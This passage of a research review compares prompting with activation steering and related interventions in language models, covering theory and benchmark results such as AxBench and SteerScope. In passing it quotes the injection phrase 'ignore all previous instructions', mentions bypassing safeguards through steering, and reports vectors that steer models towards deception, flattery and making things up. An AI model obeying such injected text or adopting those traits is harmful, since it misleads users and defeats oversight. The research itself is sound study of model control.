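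The researchers also replaced a hidden state at the end of the first prompt with a transformed version of that state and let the model continue. Even the simple shift made the answers more like those to the second prompt, and the general linear map brought them closer still. A steering vector can therefore have part of a prompt's effect without reproducing how the prompt reorganises the information. The experiments covered six models, three for text and three for text and images, and each replacement affected only one layer and one token.

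### Prompts as evidence, steering as a head start

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), describes prompting with examples and activation steering as two ways to change a model's "belief" in a concept, meaning the probability that the model acts in line with it. Examples in the prompt add evidence for the concept, while a steering vector changes the starting probability, whatever the prompt contains.

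The two effects add up on the scale of log odds, the logarithm of the probability of the behaviour divided by the probability of its absence. With *N* examples in the prompt and a steering strength of *m*,

log odds = *b* + *a* · *m* + *c* · *N*ᵏ

Here *b* is the starting point without examples or steering, *a* is the effect of one unit of steering, and *c* and *k* describe how quickly the examples add up. Because *k* is below 1, each example adds less than the one before.

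If *b* = −4, *a* = 2, *c* = 1 and *k* = ½, it takes 16 examples to bring the log odds to zero (a probability of 50%) without steering, and only 4 at a steering strength of 1. The table shows how the effect of the same amount of steering differs at different points.

| Examples in the prompt | Probability without steering | Probability at strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% |
| 9 | 27% | 73% |
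| 16 | 50% | 88% |

One unit of steering adds 10 percentage points when the prompt has no examples and 46 points when it has nine. The effect depends on what is already in the conversation, which is a problem for anyone who wants the same amount of steering to always have the same effect.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with personas such as psychopathy and narcissism. They gave the model up to 128 examples of answers that fitted the persona, then asked whether a new statement was something it would say. They computed the steering vectors by difference-in-means. Across five personas, the formula's predictions for steering strengths not used in fitting correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98 on average. It also predicted how many examples the model would need for the probability to reach 50%, with a correlation of 0.97.

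These results are good evidence that the two effects add up in this setting, but weaker evidence that the model holds anything like a belief, since the formula has four adjustable numbers and describes averages over many questions. The main tests used examples and yes-or-no answers, so it is unclear whether the formula holds for an ordinary instruction such as "be more formal". The formula also stops fitting the data at large steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect in some models. Bigelow and colleagues note that steering cannot change a model's belief in a concept the model does not represent.

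### A prompt as a change in weights

One can also express a prompt's effect as a change in the weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, start from the fact that a prompt affects later tokens through the attention step, whose output then goes into the feed-forward step. Let *a* be the attention output for a token without the instruction, and *a* + *d* the output with it. The feed-forward step starts by multiplying this list by a table of weights *W*, which gives *W*(*a* + *d*). The same result is possible without the instruction if one adds the following table to *W*:

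Δ*W* = (*Wd*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

The numerator multiplies each entry of the list *Wd* by each entry of *a*. All rows of the resulting table are multiples of *a*, so it is a rank-one update, the simplest kind of change to a table of weights. LoRA's updates are also low-rank, but their rank is usually higher than one.

For example, let *W* be a table that leaves every list unchanged, with *a* = (2, 0) and *d* = (0, 1). The instruction changes the result from (2, 0) to (2, 1). Δ*W* has the rows (0, 0) and (½, 0), and multiplying it by (2, 0) gives (0, 1), the same change the instruction made.

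But the update depends on the token. If another token has *a* = (1, 0) and the instruction again adds (0, 1), the same Δ*W* adds only (0, ½). Matching the prompt exactly would require a new update for every token, whereas a fine-tuned model uses the same weights for all tokens. Dherin and colleagues showed that one fixed update can approximate the effect of a prompt, but they tested this in a single-layer model that solves linear regression problems.

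In a full transformer, where each step adds its result to the list it received, the formula has a second part that resembles a steering vector. When a ten-layer model, also trained on linear regression, was given the calculated updates instead of the prompt, its outputs matched those with the prompt to within about a millionth. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory and again finds a rank-one update, but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

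The equivalence is exact, but it holds for any prompt, including a meaningless one, and even for a model with random weights. It therefore does not show that a model learns from a prompt the way it learns from training. Dherin and colleagues did find that the calculated updates and ordinary fine-tuning reduced errors in similar ways, but again only on linear regression.

### Not every intervention has a matching prompt

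Every prompt corresponds to some change in hidden states, but *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves that not every change in hidden states corresponds to a prompt. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so they produce finitely many hidden states, and adding a steering vector almost surely produces a state outside that set. Even if someone chooses the vector to match a prompt's hidden state at one token, the states will almost surely differ at the next.

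The theorem concerns exact equality, so even a difference in the tenth decimal place counts. Still, it means that success with one method doesn't prove the other would work. If researchers can bypass a model's safeguards by steering it, users who can only type prompts may still be unable to.

### Steering only at the start

Prompting and steering also differ in timing. A prompt comes before the reply and affects it through attention, while steering usually adds a vector at every token. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) investigated whether steering could work more like a prompt.

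The first proof concerns a single attention head, one of several parts that make up an attention step. The head takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. Suppose the last token of a request has weight 1 and value 2, and an extra prompt token would have weight 3 and value 6. Changing the last token's hidden state so that it has weight 4 and value (1 × 2 + 3 × 6) / 4 = 5 gives the same average without the extra token.

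Such a change exists if the token's weight can be adjusted without altering its value and all other hidden states stay fixed. But the match is specific to the later token reading the information. It becomes less accurate as that token's hidden state changes, and longer prompts are generally harder to match. Zhu and Zhu do not claim that steering and prompting are equivalent when a whole model generates text freely.

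Prefix Steering adds an ordinary steering vector only at the last token of the prompt and sometimes at the first few tokens of the reply. In one example, steering a single token made the model begin its reply to a dangerous request with "Sorry" and continue with a refusal. Across four models and five tasks, steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, with less damage to the models' other abilities.

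Steering at the start of a response also changed how models formatted the final answer to a mathematics problem, after a long stretch of reasoning. Prompting worked well when Zhu and Zhu wanted the answer in a box, which is how models tend to present it, but steering worked better when they wanted plain text. They do not know whether the effect lasts because the early change persists in the hidden states or because the first few words shape the rest of the response.

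### Dials that take a description

Some newer methods convert a written description of what the user wants into an intervention. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to turn a written request into a steering vector, even if the request was not in its training data. Users therefore do not need to collect examples for each new concept or search through an autoencoder's features. *HyperTransport* does something similar for image models, and users can provide a reference picture instead of a description.

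*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a description with an adjustable strength. Roughly as a diffusion model does with pictures, the method moves a hidden state part of the way towards random noise, then brings it back, guided by a description such as "Be concise and harmless". A setting between 0 and 1 controls how far the state moves towards noise. At low settings the result stays close to the original state, and at high settings the description has more influence. Since one description can contain several requirements, the user does not have to add up separate vectors that might interfere with each other.

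A user can describe a concept to read it from a hidden state as well as to set it. To read it, the same network reconstructs the state under several candidate descriptions, such as "toxic" and "not toxic", and picks the description that gives the smallest error.

These methods combine features of prompting and of setting a variable directly. The user sets the amount as a number, but a network still has to interpret the words, and the user cannot see how it has interpreted "concise". If the result is wrong, the network may have translated the words into the wrong intervention, or the model may have responded to the intervention in an unintended way.

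### Isn't a prompt already an understandable variable?

One objection to steering with internal variables is that a prompt such as "Make this reply more formal" is at least as easy to understand as any internal variable. A person can read and edit the prompt, and the output changes in response. Language also offers far more settings than any concept library.

A person can understand a prompt's instruction without understanding how it leads to the output. The model responds to a particular sequence of tokens, and the meaning that a person reads is only one aspect of that sequence, so prompts with the same meaning can have different effects. Results can change with the formatting or the order of examples, and Heyman and Vandeputte found that equivalent instructions changed the hidden states in measurably different ways.

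A prompt also records only what the person asked for. The word "formal" stays in the prompt even if the reply turns out casual, just as the smile label in a conditional GAN stays the same even if the generated face isn't smiling. A variable that measures formality in the hidden states could reveal the failure while the model is still generating the reply.

However, steering vectors share much of this problem. A vector's name may be as easy to understand as a prompt, and the person steering knows exactly what changed at one point in the computation, but nobody can read how the later layers turn that change into text. The name may also describe the vector poorly. Venkatesh and Kurapath computed two vectors for sentiment that pointed in largely opposite directions. A concept bottleneck such as the one in Steerling-8B explains more, because it shows how much each concept contributes to a logit,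 but only for the last step of the computation.

For many tasks, users only need to understand the instruction. Someone who wants a formal letter can read the result and ask again. How the model gets from the instruction to the output matters more when the output is hard to check, as with a protein sequence, or when a developer has to find out why a request failed. The objection is therefore right that people don't need internal variables to express what they want, but they still need a way to find faults.

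### What dials cannot express, and what they add

A variable that controls one concept has a single setting, which can't express many requests. A prompt can add a condition in a few words, as in "Be formal unless the recipient is a friend." To do the same with a formality vector, someone would have to write a rule for switching the vector on and off and find a way to tell whether the recipient is a friend.

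Relations between objects are also hard to specify by adding vectors. Suppose a person wants a picture of a red cube to the left of a blue one and adds vectors for "red", "blue", "cube" and "left". The sum would be the same if they wanted the blue cube on the left, so it doesn't specify which cube goes where. More elaborate interventions could act on different parts of the picture separately, but the person would then have to specify those parts too.

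A library also covers only the concepts that someone included or an autoencoder found. Few of Steerling-8B's known concepts describe tone, for example, so a user who wants a reply that sounds like a tired tour guide may not find a matching concept. Methods that take descriptions reduce this limitation, though how well they handle unusual requests depends on their training.

Changing an internal variable mainly adds continuous control over the degree of an effect, since the steering strength can take any value. But these values need calibration, and Bigelow and colleagues' formula implies that one calibration will not suit every prompt.

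An intervention also lies outside the text. Inserting "ignore all previous instructions" into a document may get a model to disregard its prompt, but a steering vector is not one of the instructions that sentence refers to. Heyman and Vandeputte cite robustness to such attacks as one advantage of steering. The protection is limited if the effects of steering and of evidence in the text are additive, because enough text with the opposite effect could still outweigh the vector.

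Finally, interventions are easy to reverse. A developer can change an intervention's strength between two requests without any training, which is a clear advantage over full fine-tuning. The advantage over prompting is small, since deleting a sentence from a prompt is just as easy. Within a conversation, the effects of an intervention or a prompt do not disappear completely when the developer removes it. Prefix Steering works because a brief intervention continues to affect the reply after it has stopped. To undo the effect fully, the developer has to regenerate the text from the point where the steering began.

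## Which way of steering works best in tests?

Ostermann and colleagues' ratings combine studies that used different models, tasks and measures. Since early 2025, several groups have compared methods directly, using the same model, requests and scoring for each. Prompting usually came first or close to it, and most interventions with a stronger effect on the target did more damage to the rest of the output.

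### Five hundred concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering a model towards 500 concepts taken from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction, such as writing a poem, and work a concept such as baseball into its reply. To test prompting, a second language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

A language model then judged each reply, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for how clearly the concept appears (*C*), how well the reply addresses the instruction (*I*) and how fluent it is (*F*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

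score = 3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. A fluent poem about the sea that never mentions baseball gets 0 points for the concept, 2 for following the request and 2 for fluency, so its overall score is 0. A fluent text that is clearly about baseball but only loosely a poem gets 2, 1 and 2 points, for an overall score of 1.5. A method therefore scores poorly if it pushes the concept so hard that the reply no longer follows the request, or if it leaves the reply unchanged.

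Five people also rated 30 replies each. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with each other and 0.58 with the judge's, so the judge's ratings matched people's about as well as people's matched each other's, though neither match was very close.

The table shows the scores for two Gemma models with concepts from layer 20, as Heyman and Vandeputte list them.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
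|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | not listed |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 (a learned direction) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 |

Prompting scored highest on both models, and on the larger one it scored more than five times as high as the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder came last even though the test concepts were descriptions of its own features. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, did better than the autoencoder by learning a direction from example replies.

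They also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text from the model's hidden states. Difference-in-means was the best at detection but one of the weakest at steering, so a direction that detects a concept well can still be poor for steering.

### Traits, people and formats

The AxBench concepts are mostly things a text can mention. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) instead tested 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, talking like a pirate and impersonating Marie Curie. They computed difference-in-means vectors for Llama 3.1 8B and added them at layer 15. GPT-4.1 rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the replies showed the behaviour.

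| Kind of behaviour | Steering vector | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for style and format varied. Vectors worked well for double spacing, but often did worse than prompting for capital letters.

Bas and Novak think that a vector can change how a model tends to write but cannot supply knowledge. To sound like Marie Curie, a model has to draw on facts about her life, and a prompt with her name helps it retrieve them. This explanation fits the scores, though steering at a different layer might have worked better for public figures. The vectors' small advantage for misaligned behaviour may also have come from developers training models to decline requests to deceive people, which could have weakened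 the prompts but not the vectors.

Steering with vectors also made replies much less relevant and coherent. The steered model scored 44.0 for relevance to the question and 49.3 for coherence, while the two prompted models, Llama and GPT-4.1, scored about 80 and 88. These averages cover all trials, at steering strengths from 1 to 20, so the loss may be smaller at a well-chosen strength. As the strength increased, the behaviour became clearer at first and then weaker, while relevance and coherence fell throughout.

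Bas and Novak tested whether a vector steers better if its positive and negative examples are further apart in the model's hidden states. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation was −0.045, so this distance did not help predict which vectors would work.

### The cost in correct answers

Steering can add mistakes to a model's replies even when they remain fluent and relevant. To test for this, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, asked two Llama models 171 exam questions from 57 subjects while steering them towards 14 behaviours, such as being humorous or concise. They used Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that turns a written request into an intervention. It generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds the sparse autoencoder features that distinguish them, and chooses new values for those features.

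| Model and method | Behaviour (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no steering | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompting | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama 70B, no steering | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompting | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |

In this test, the internal method had a larger effect on the target than prompting, which hardly changed the average. One reason is that answers to exam questions are already professional and analytical, which leaves little room to increase either. Humour and emotion were almost absent without steering, and Auto Steer usually raised them to 4 or 5.

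Steering towards these behaviours also caused some of the largest drops in accuracy. The 8B model got 32.2% of the questions right when steered towards humour and 24.7% when steered to be educational, which is about what it would get by guessing among four options. Some of the loss may be due to formatting, because Sprejer and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if it did not mark its final answer as requested.

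They used only the tool's default strength. Durmus and colleagues had found a range of strengths in which steering features of Claude 3 Sonnet barely affected knowledge scores, so a lower setting might have preserved more correct answers, probably with less effect on behaviour. On the 8B model, combining Auto Steer with prompting produced a stronger effect than Auto Steer alone (3.9) and more correct answers (52.9%), though still fewer than with no steering.

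### From a general aim to exact words

Requests also differ in how much they specify. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, which tests control of personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. At the first level, the aim might be to express autonomy. The second level specifies the manner, such as presenting decisions as the speaker's own, and the third requires particular words, such as "self-authored".

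The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three areas. The score is again the harmonic mean of the concept, instruction and fluency scores, but on a scale from 0 to 4. RePS learns a steering vector from pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

| Method | General aim | Manner | Exact words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
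| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Difference-in-means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that prompting is better overall, but it was not better at every level. For a general aim, difference-in-means did as well as prompting on Gemma, and on the Llama and Qwen models it came within 0.2 points of a prompt without examples. It did much better than in AxBench, perhaps because its examples were pairs of replies that differed in as few words as possible and Xu and colleagues chose the strength using separate validation questions.

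For exact words, difference-in-means was hardly better than no steering. The comparison at this level strongly favours prompting, because the prompt contains the required words and the model only has to copy them, while a vector has to make one phrase likely out of everything the model could write. The test therefore shows that vectors are bad at producing exact wording, but it doesn't show how well they can make a reply slightly more cheerful.

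### Two attempts to catch up with prompting

In May 2026, two papers reported better results for internal methods on AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that sparse autoencoders had done badly partly because of their labels. Instead of labels written by language models, they used tags that people had put on their Stack Exchange posts. A feature that was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, while Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all.

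With these changes, features from several forums scored about as well as LoRA on Gemma-2-9B. Prompting also improved, possibly because the new labels were simpler, and stayed ahead. The gap between features and prompts mostly closed on the concept rating alone, so prompting's remaining lead came largely from relevance and fluency. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

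The researchers first removed features that seemed to have little effect on the output, then kept only the 50 best matches between features and labels from each set of candidates. Their experiment therefore shows that some features steer well, but a user with a particular concept in mind may not find one for it.

Heyman and Vandeputte improved the steering vector by training it to imitate a prompt. A-PSR, the version of their method that intervenes in every layer, scored 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. A-PSR expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but its replies on the smaller model were noticeably less relevant.

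They also compared the methods at equal coherence, which is fairer because a method can't gain by making the text worse. They steered three models towards being evil, flattering and prone to making things up, and adjusted the steering strength until the replies were as coherent as those from prompting. With A-PSR, two Llama models expressed the traits slightly more strongly than with prompting, and Qwen2.5-7B expressed them clearly more strongly (83.9 against 71.6 out of 100). Bas and Novak also found vectors competitive for general tendencies like these.

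Gemma-2-9B still followed more formatting instructions with a prompt (85.7%) than with steering alone (at most 71.9%). Combining a prompt with the single-layer version of the method worked best, reaching 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence. On Mistral-7B, the same combination raised the figure from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5.

### Twenty-three methods and their side effects

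AxBench would not detect a vector that makes a model worse at arithmetic. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces SteerScope, a set of 15 measures, and uses it to compare 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The methods are 19 ways of changing hidden states, two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning. Most methods used the same 500 concepts and up to 72 pairs of example replies per concept.

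One measure is the AxBench rating of how clearly the concept appears. Eleven others cover side effects on things such as relevance, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias and the refusal of harmful requests. The last three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training examples.

To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues divide each loss by the range of its scale and take the average:

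side effect = (1/11) Σ (score without steering − score with steering) / range

For measures such as bias, where a lower value is better, the sign is reversed. A result of 0.10 means that steering worsened the model's performance by an average of 10% of each scale's range.

The table shows some of the results for Gemma-2-2B from a test with 50 concepts and English instructions. Each rating is out of 2, and the combined score is the harmonic mean of the ratings, as in AxBench.

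| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| Prompting with a fixed sentence | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

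A-PSR expressed the concepts most strongly, scoring a third of a point higher than prompting, but it scored slightly more than a third of a point lower on relevance. LoRA also expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting and lost some relevance, but both differences were smaller. Difference-in-means did worse than prompting on both measures, with about a third of the gain in concept expression and more than twice the loss of relevance.

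A-PSR still beat prompting on the combined score. This score is the harmonic mean of three ratings, so a reply without the concept scores 0. A method can therefore score higher by getting the concept into more replies, even if they become less relevant. For example, a reply with ratings of 0, 2 and 2 scores 0, while one with ratings of 1, 1 and 2 scores 1.2.

The result changes when all eleven side effects are counted. At the strength with the best combined score, A-PSR's average side effect was 0.11 on the smaller model and 0.12 on the larger one. Yang and colleagues found that, on either model, any activation method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also had larger side effects overall. For methods with adjustable strength, increasing the strength generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects.

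This conclusion might depend on weighting all eleven measures equally, and a user who cares only about mathematics would weight them differently. To check, the researchers drew a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method beat prompting on both counts. When the weights were concentrated on a few measures, this was still true in 89% of cases for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. Prompting is therefore a solid choice for most users, though someone who cares about only a few measures may have a better option.

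Steering can also shift safety-related behaviour that nobody meant to change, which *SteeringSafety* (2025) measures across several kinds of such behaviour.

### How far the result holds

Like interventions, prompts can have stronger side effects when they have a stronger target effect. On Gemma-2-9B, a fixed sentence telling the model to include the concept, even where it made no sense, raised concept expression by 1.45 points and lowered relevance by 0.51. A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.41 and lowered relevance by 0.20, while the more carefully written prompts raised concept expression by 1.08 and lowered relevance by 0.04. On this model, A-PSR was therefore a better choice than the fixed sentence if relevance was the main concern.

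Part of the lost relevance may also come from the examples, which were generated with instructions to write replies related to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". A method trained on such replies may learn to neglect the user's request. Learned methods might lose less relevance if the examples answered the request.

A-PSR's lead in the combined score depended on having enough examples. In a separate test with 24 labelled replies per concept instead of 144, A-PSR gained 0.63 on the smaller model and 0.91 on the larger one, while prompting gained 0.79 and 1.06. Prompting needs no training examples, so it has a clear advantage for trying a new concept quickly.

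Yang and colleagues also gave the models instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Most methods expressed the concept about as strongly as in English, but the side effects usually grew. With difference-in-means on the smaller model, the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58, so testing only in English would have missed more than half of the damage. On this model, prompting kept all of its combined gain, A-PSR kept 92% and difference-in-means kept 46%.

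At low strengths, certain vectors had the side effect of raising the smaller model's accuracy on knowledge questions, and reversing the vector removed the gain or turned it into a loss. If steering harmed the model only by disturbing it, the direction would not matter in this way. The result fits the view that a concept's direction overlaps with the directions for other abilities.

### Why a good reading is not enough

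Methods that learn an intervention generally did better than those that take a direction from the hidden states or from an autoencoder. Yang and colleagues suggest that learned methods benefit from feedback during training. Training involves applying the intervention, measuring how far the result is from the desired one, and adjusting the intervention to reduce the error. Computing a difference-in-means vector, by contrast, doesn't involve checking what the model writes when the vector is added.

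The letter-opening model with an extra third number shows how the two can differ. This number is 1 for letters to doctors, and the output rows don't use it. Suppose most of the formal examples are letters to doctors, and the scale of the third number is larger, so that the difference between the formal and informal averages is (0.5, 0, 3). This direction separates the two groups very well, mainly because of the third number. But raising the logit of "Dear" by 2 requires adding the direction at a strength of 4, which also raises the third number by 12.

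This does no harm in the toy model, but in a real model later layers may use the third number for something else, and a value so far outside the normal range could disrupt the text. Training on the output would reach the same logit with (2, 0, 0). It would change only the first number, because changing the third brings no improvement.

A comparison in SteerScope supports this explanation. A linear probe is also trained, but only to detect the concept. Used as a steering vector, it raised concept expression by 0.11 points on the smaller model and 0.23 on the larger. ReFT-r1, which is trained both to detect the concept and to write about it, raised it by 0.68 and 1.24. What a method is trained to do therefore seems to matter more than whether it is trained at all. There are exceptions, such as SSV, which also learns from example replies but gained 0.71 on the smaller model and only 0.19 on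 the larger.

These results suggest that understanding a variable is not enough to control a model with it. Difference-in-means found directions that track concepts well, but steering with them worked poorly. The sparse autoencoder's failure is less clear evidence. Jørgensen and Hansen improved its results partly by correcting the labels, so some of its features may have failed because people had misunderstood them. Steerling-8B fits the pattern, because its named concepts steered better after the model was trained to respond to them.

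Understanding may still help people choose what to control. A person who uses A-PSR also selects a named concept and a strength. But A-PSR performs better because it imitates a working prompt, and nobody had to understand how that prompt affects the model.

### What the tests leave out

Most of the models in these comparisons of prompting and interventions had between 2 and 9 billion weights, and the largest was a Llama with 70 billion. The leading models of late 2026, none of which was tested, follow written instructions much better. That would favour prompting, but larger models may also have cleaner directions, which would favour interventions. The effect of size is unclear even between 2 and 9 billion weights, where A-PSR's lead over prompting shrank from 0.14 to 0.05 in Heyman and Vandeputte's test but grew from 0.10 to 0.15 in SteerScope.

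The choice of layer may also have worsened some methods' results. Yang and colleagues applied single-layer interventions at layer 20 in both models, about three quarters of the way through the smaller one and halfway through the larger. A-PSR avoids this problem because it acts on every layer.

None of the comparisons included a model with a concept bottleneck. Madsen and colleagues tested one such model, Steerling-8B, but they used different concepts and only two of the three AxBench ratings, so its scores do not show where it would rank.

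The tests also don't measure how precisely a method controls the amount of a concept, which is the main advantage people claim for internal variables. The AxBench rating has only three levels, and the highest means that the concept is clearly present. Researchers then choose the steering strength with the best score, so a method gets no credit for producing exactly as much of a concept as someone wanted. A well-calibrated vector could score lower than one that always produces too much.

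All the targets have short descriptions, which suits prompting. In Vafa and colleagues' study, choosing among pictures helped people most when the goal was an abstract pattern that is hard to describe. A comparable test for text might measure how well a model matches the tone of a sample letter when steered with vectors computed from the letter, and when prompted by people who have read it.

Each test steered outputs towards one target at a time, so the results do not show which method would work better for several targets at once, such as a reply that is formal, short and friendly.
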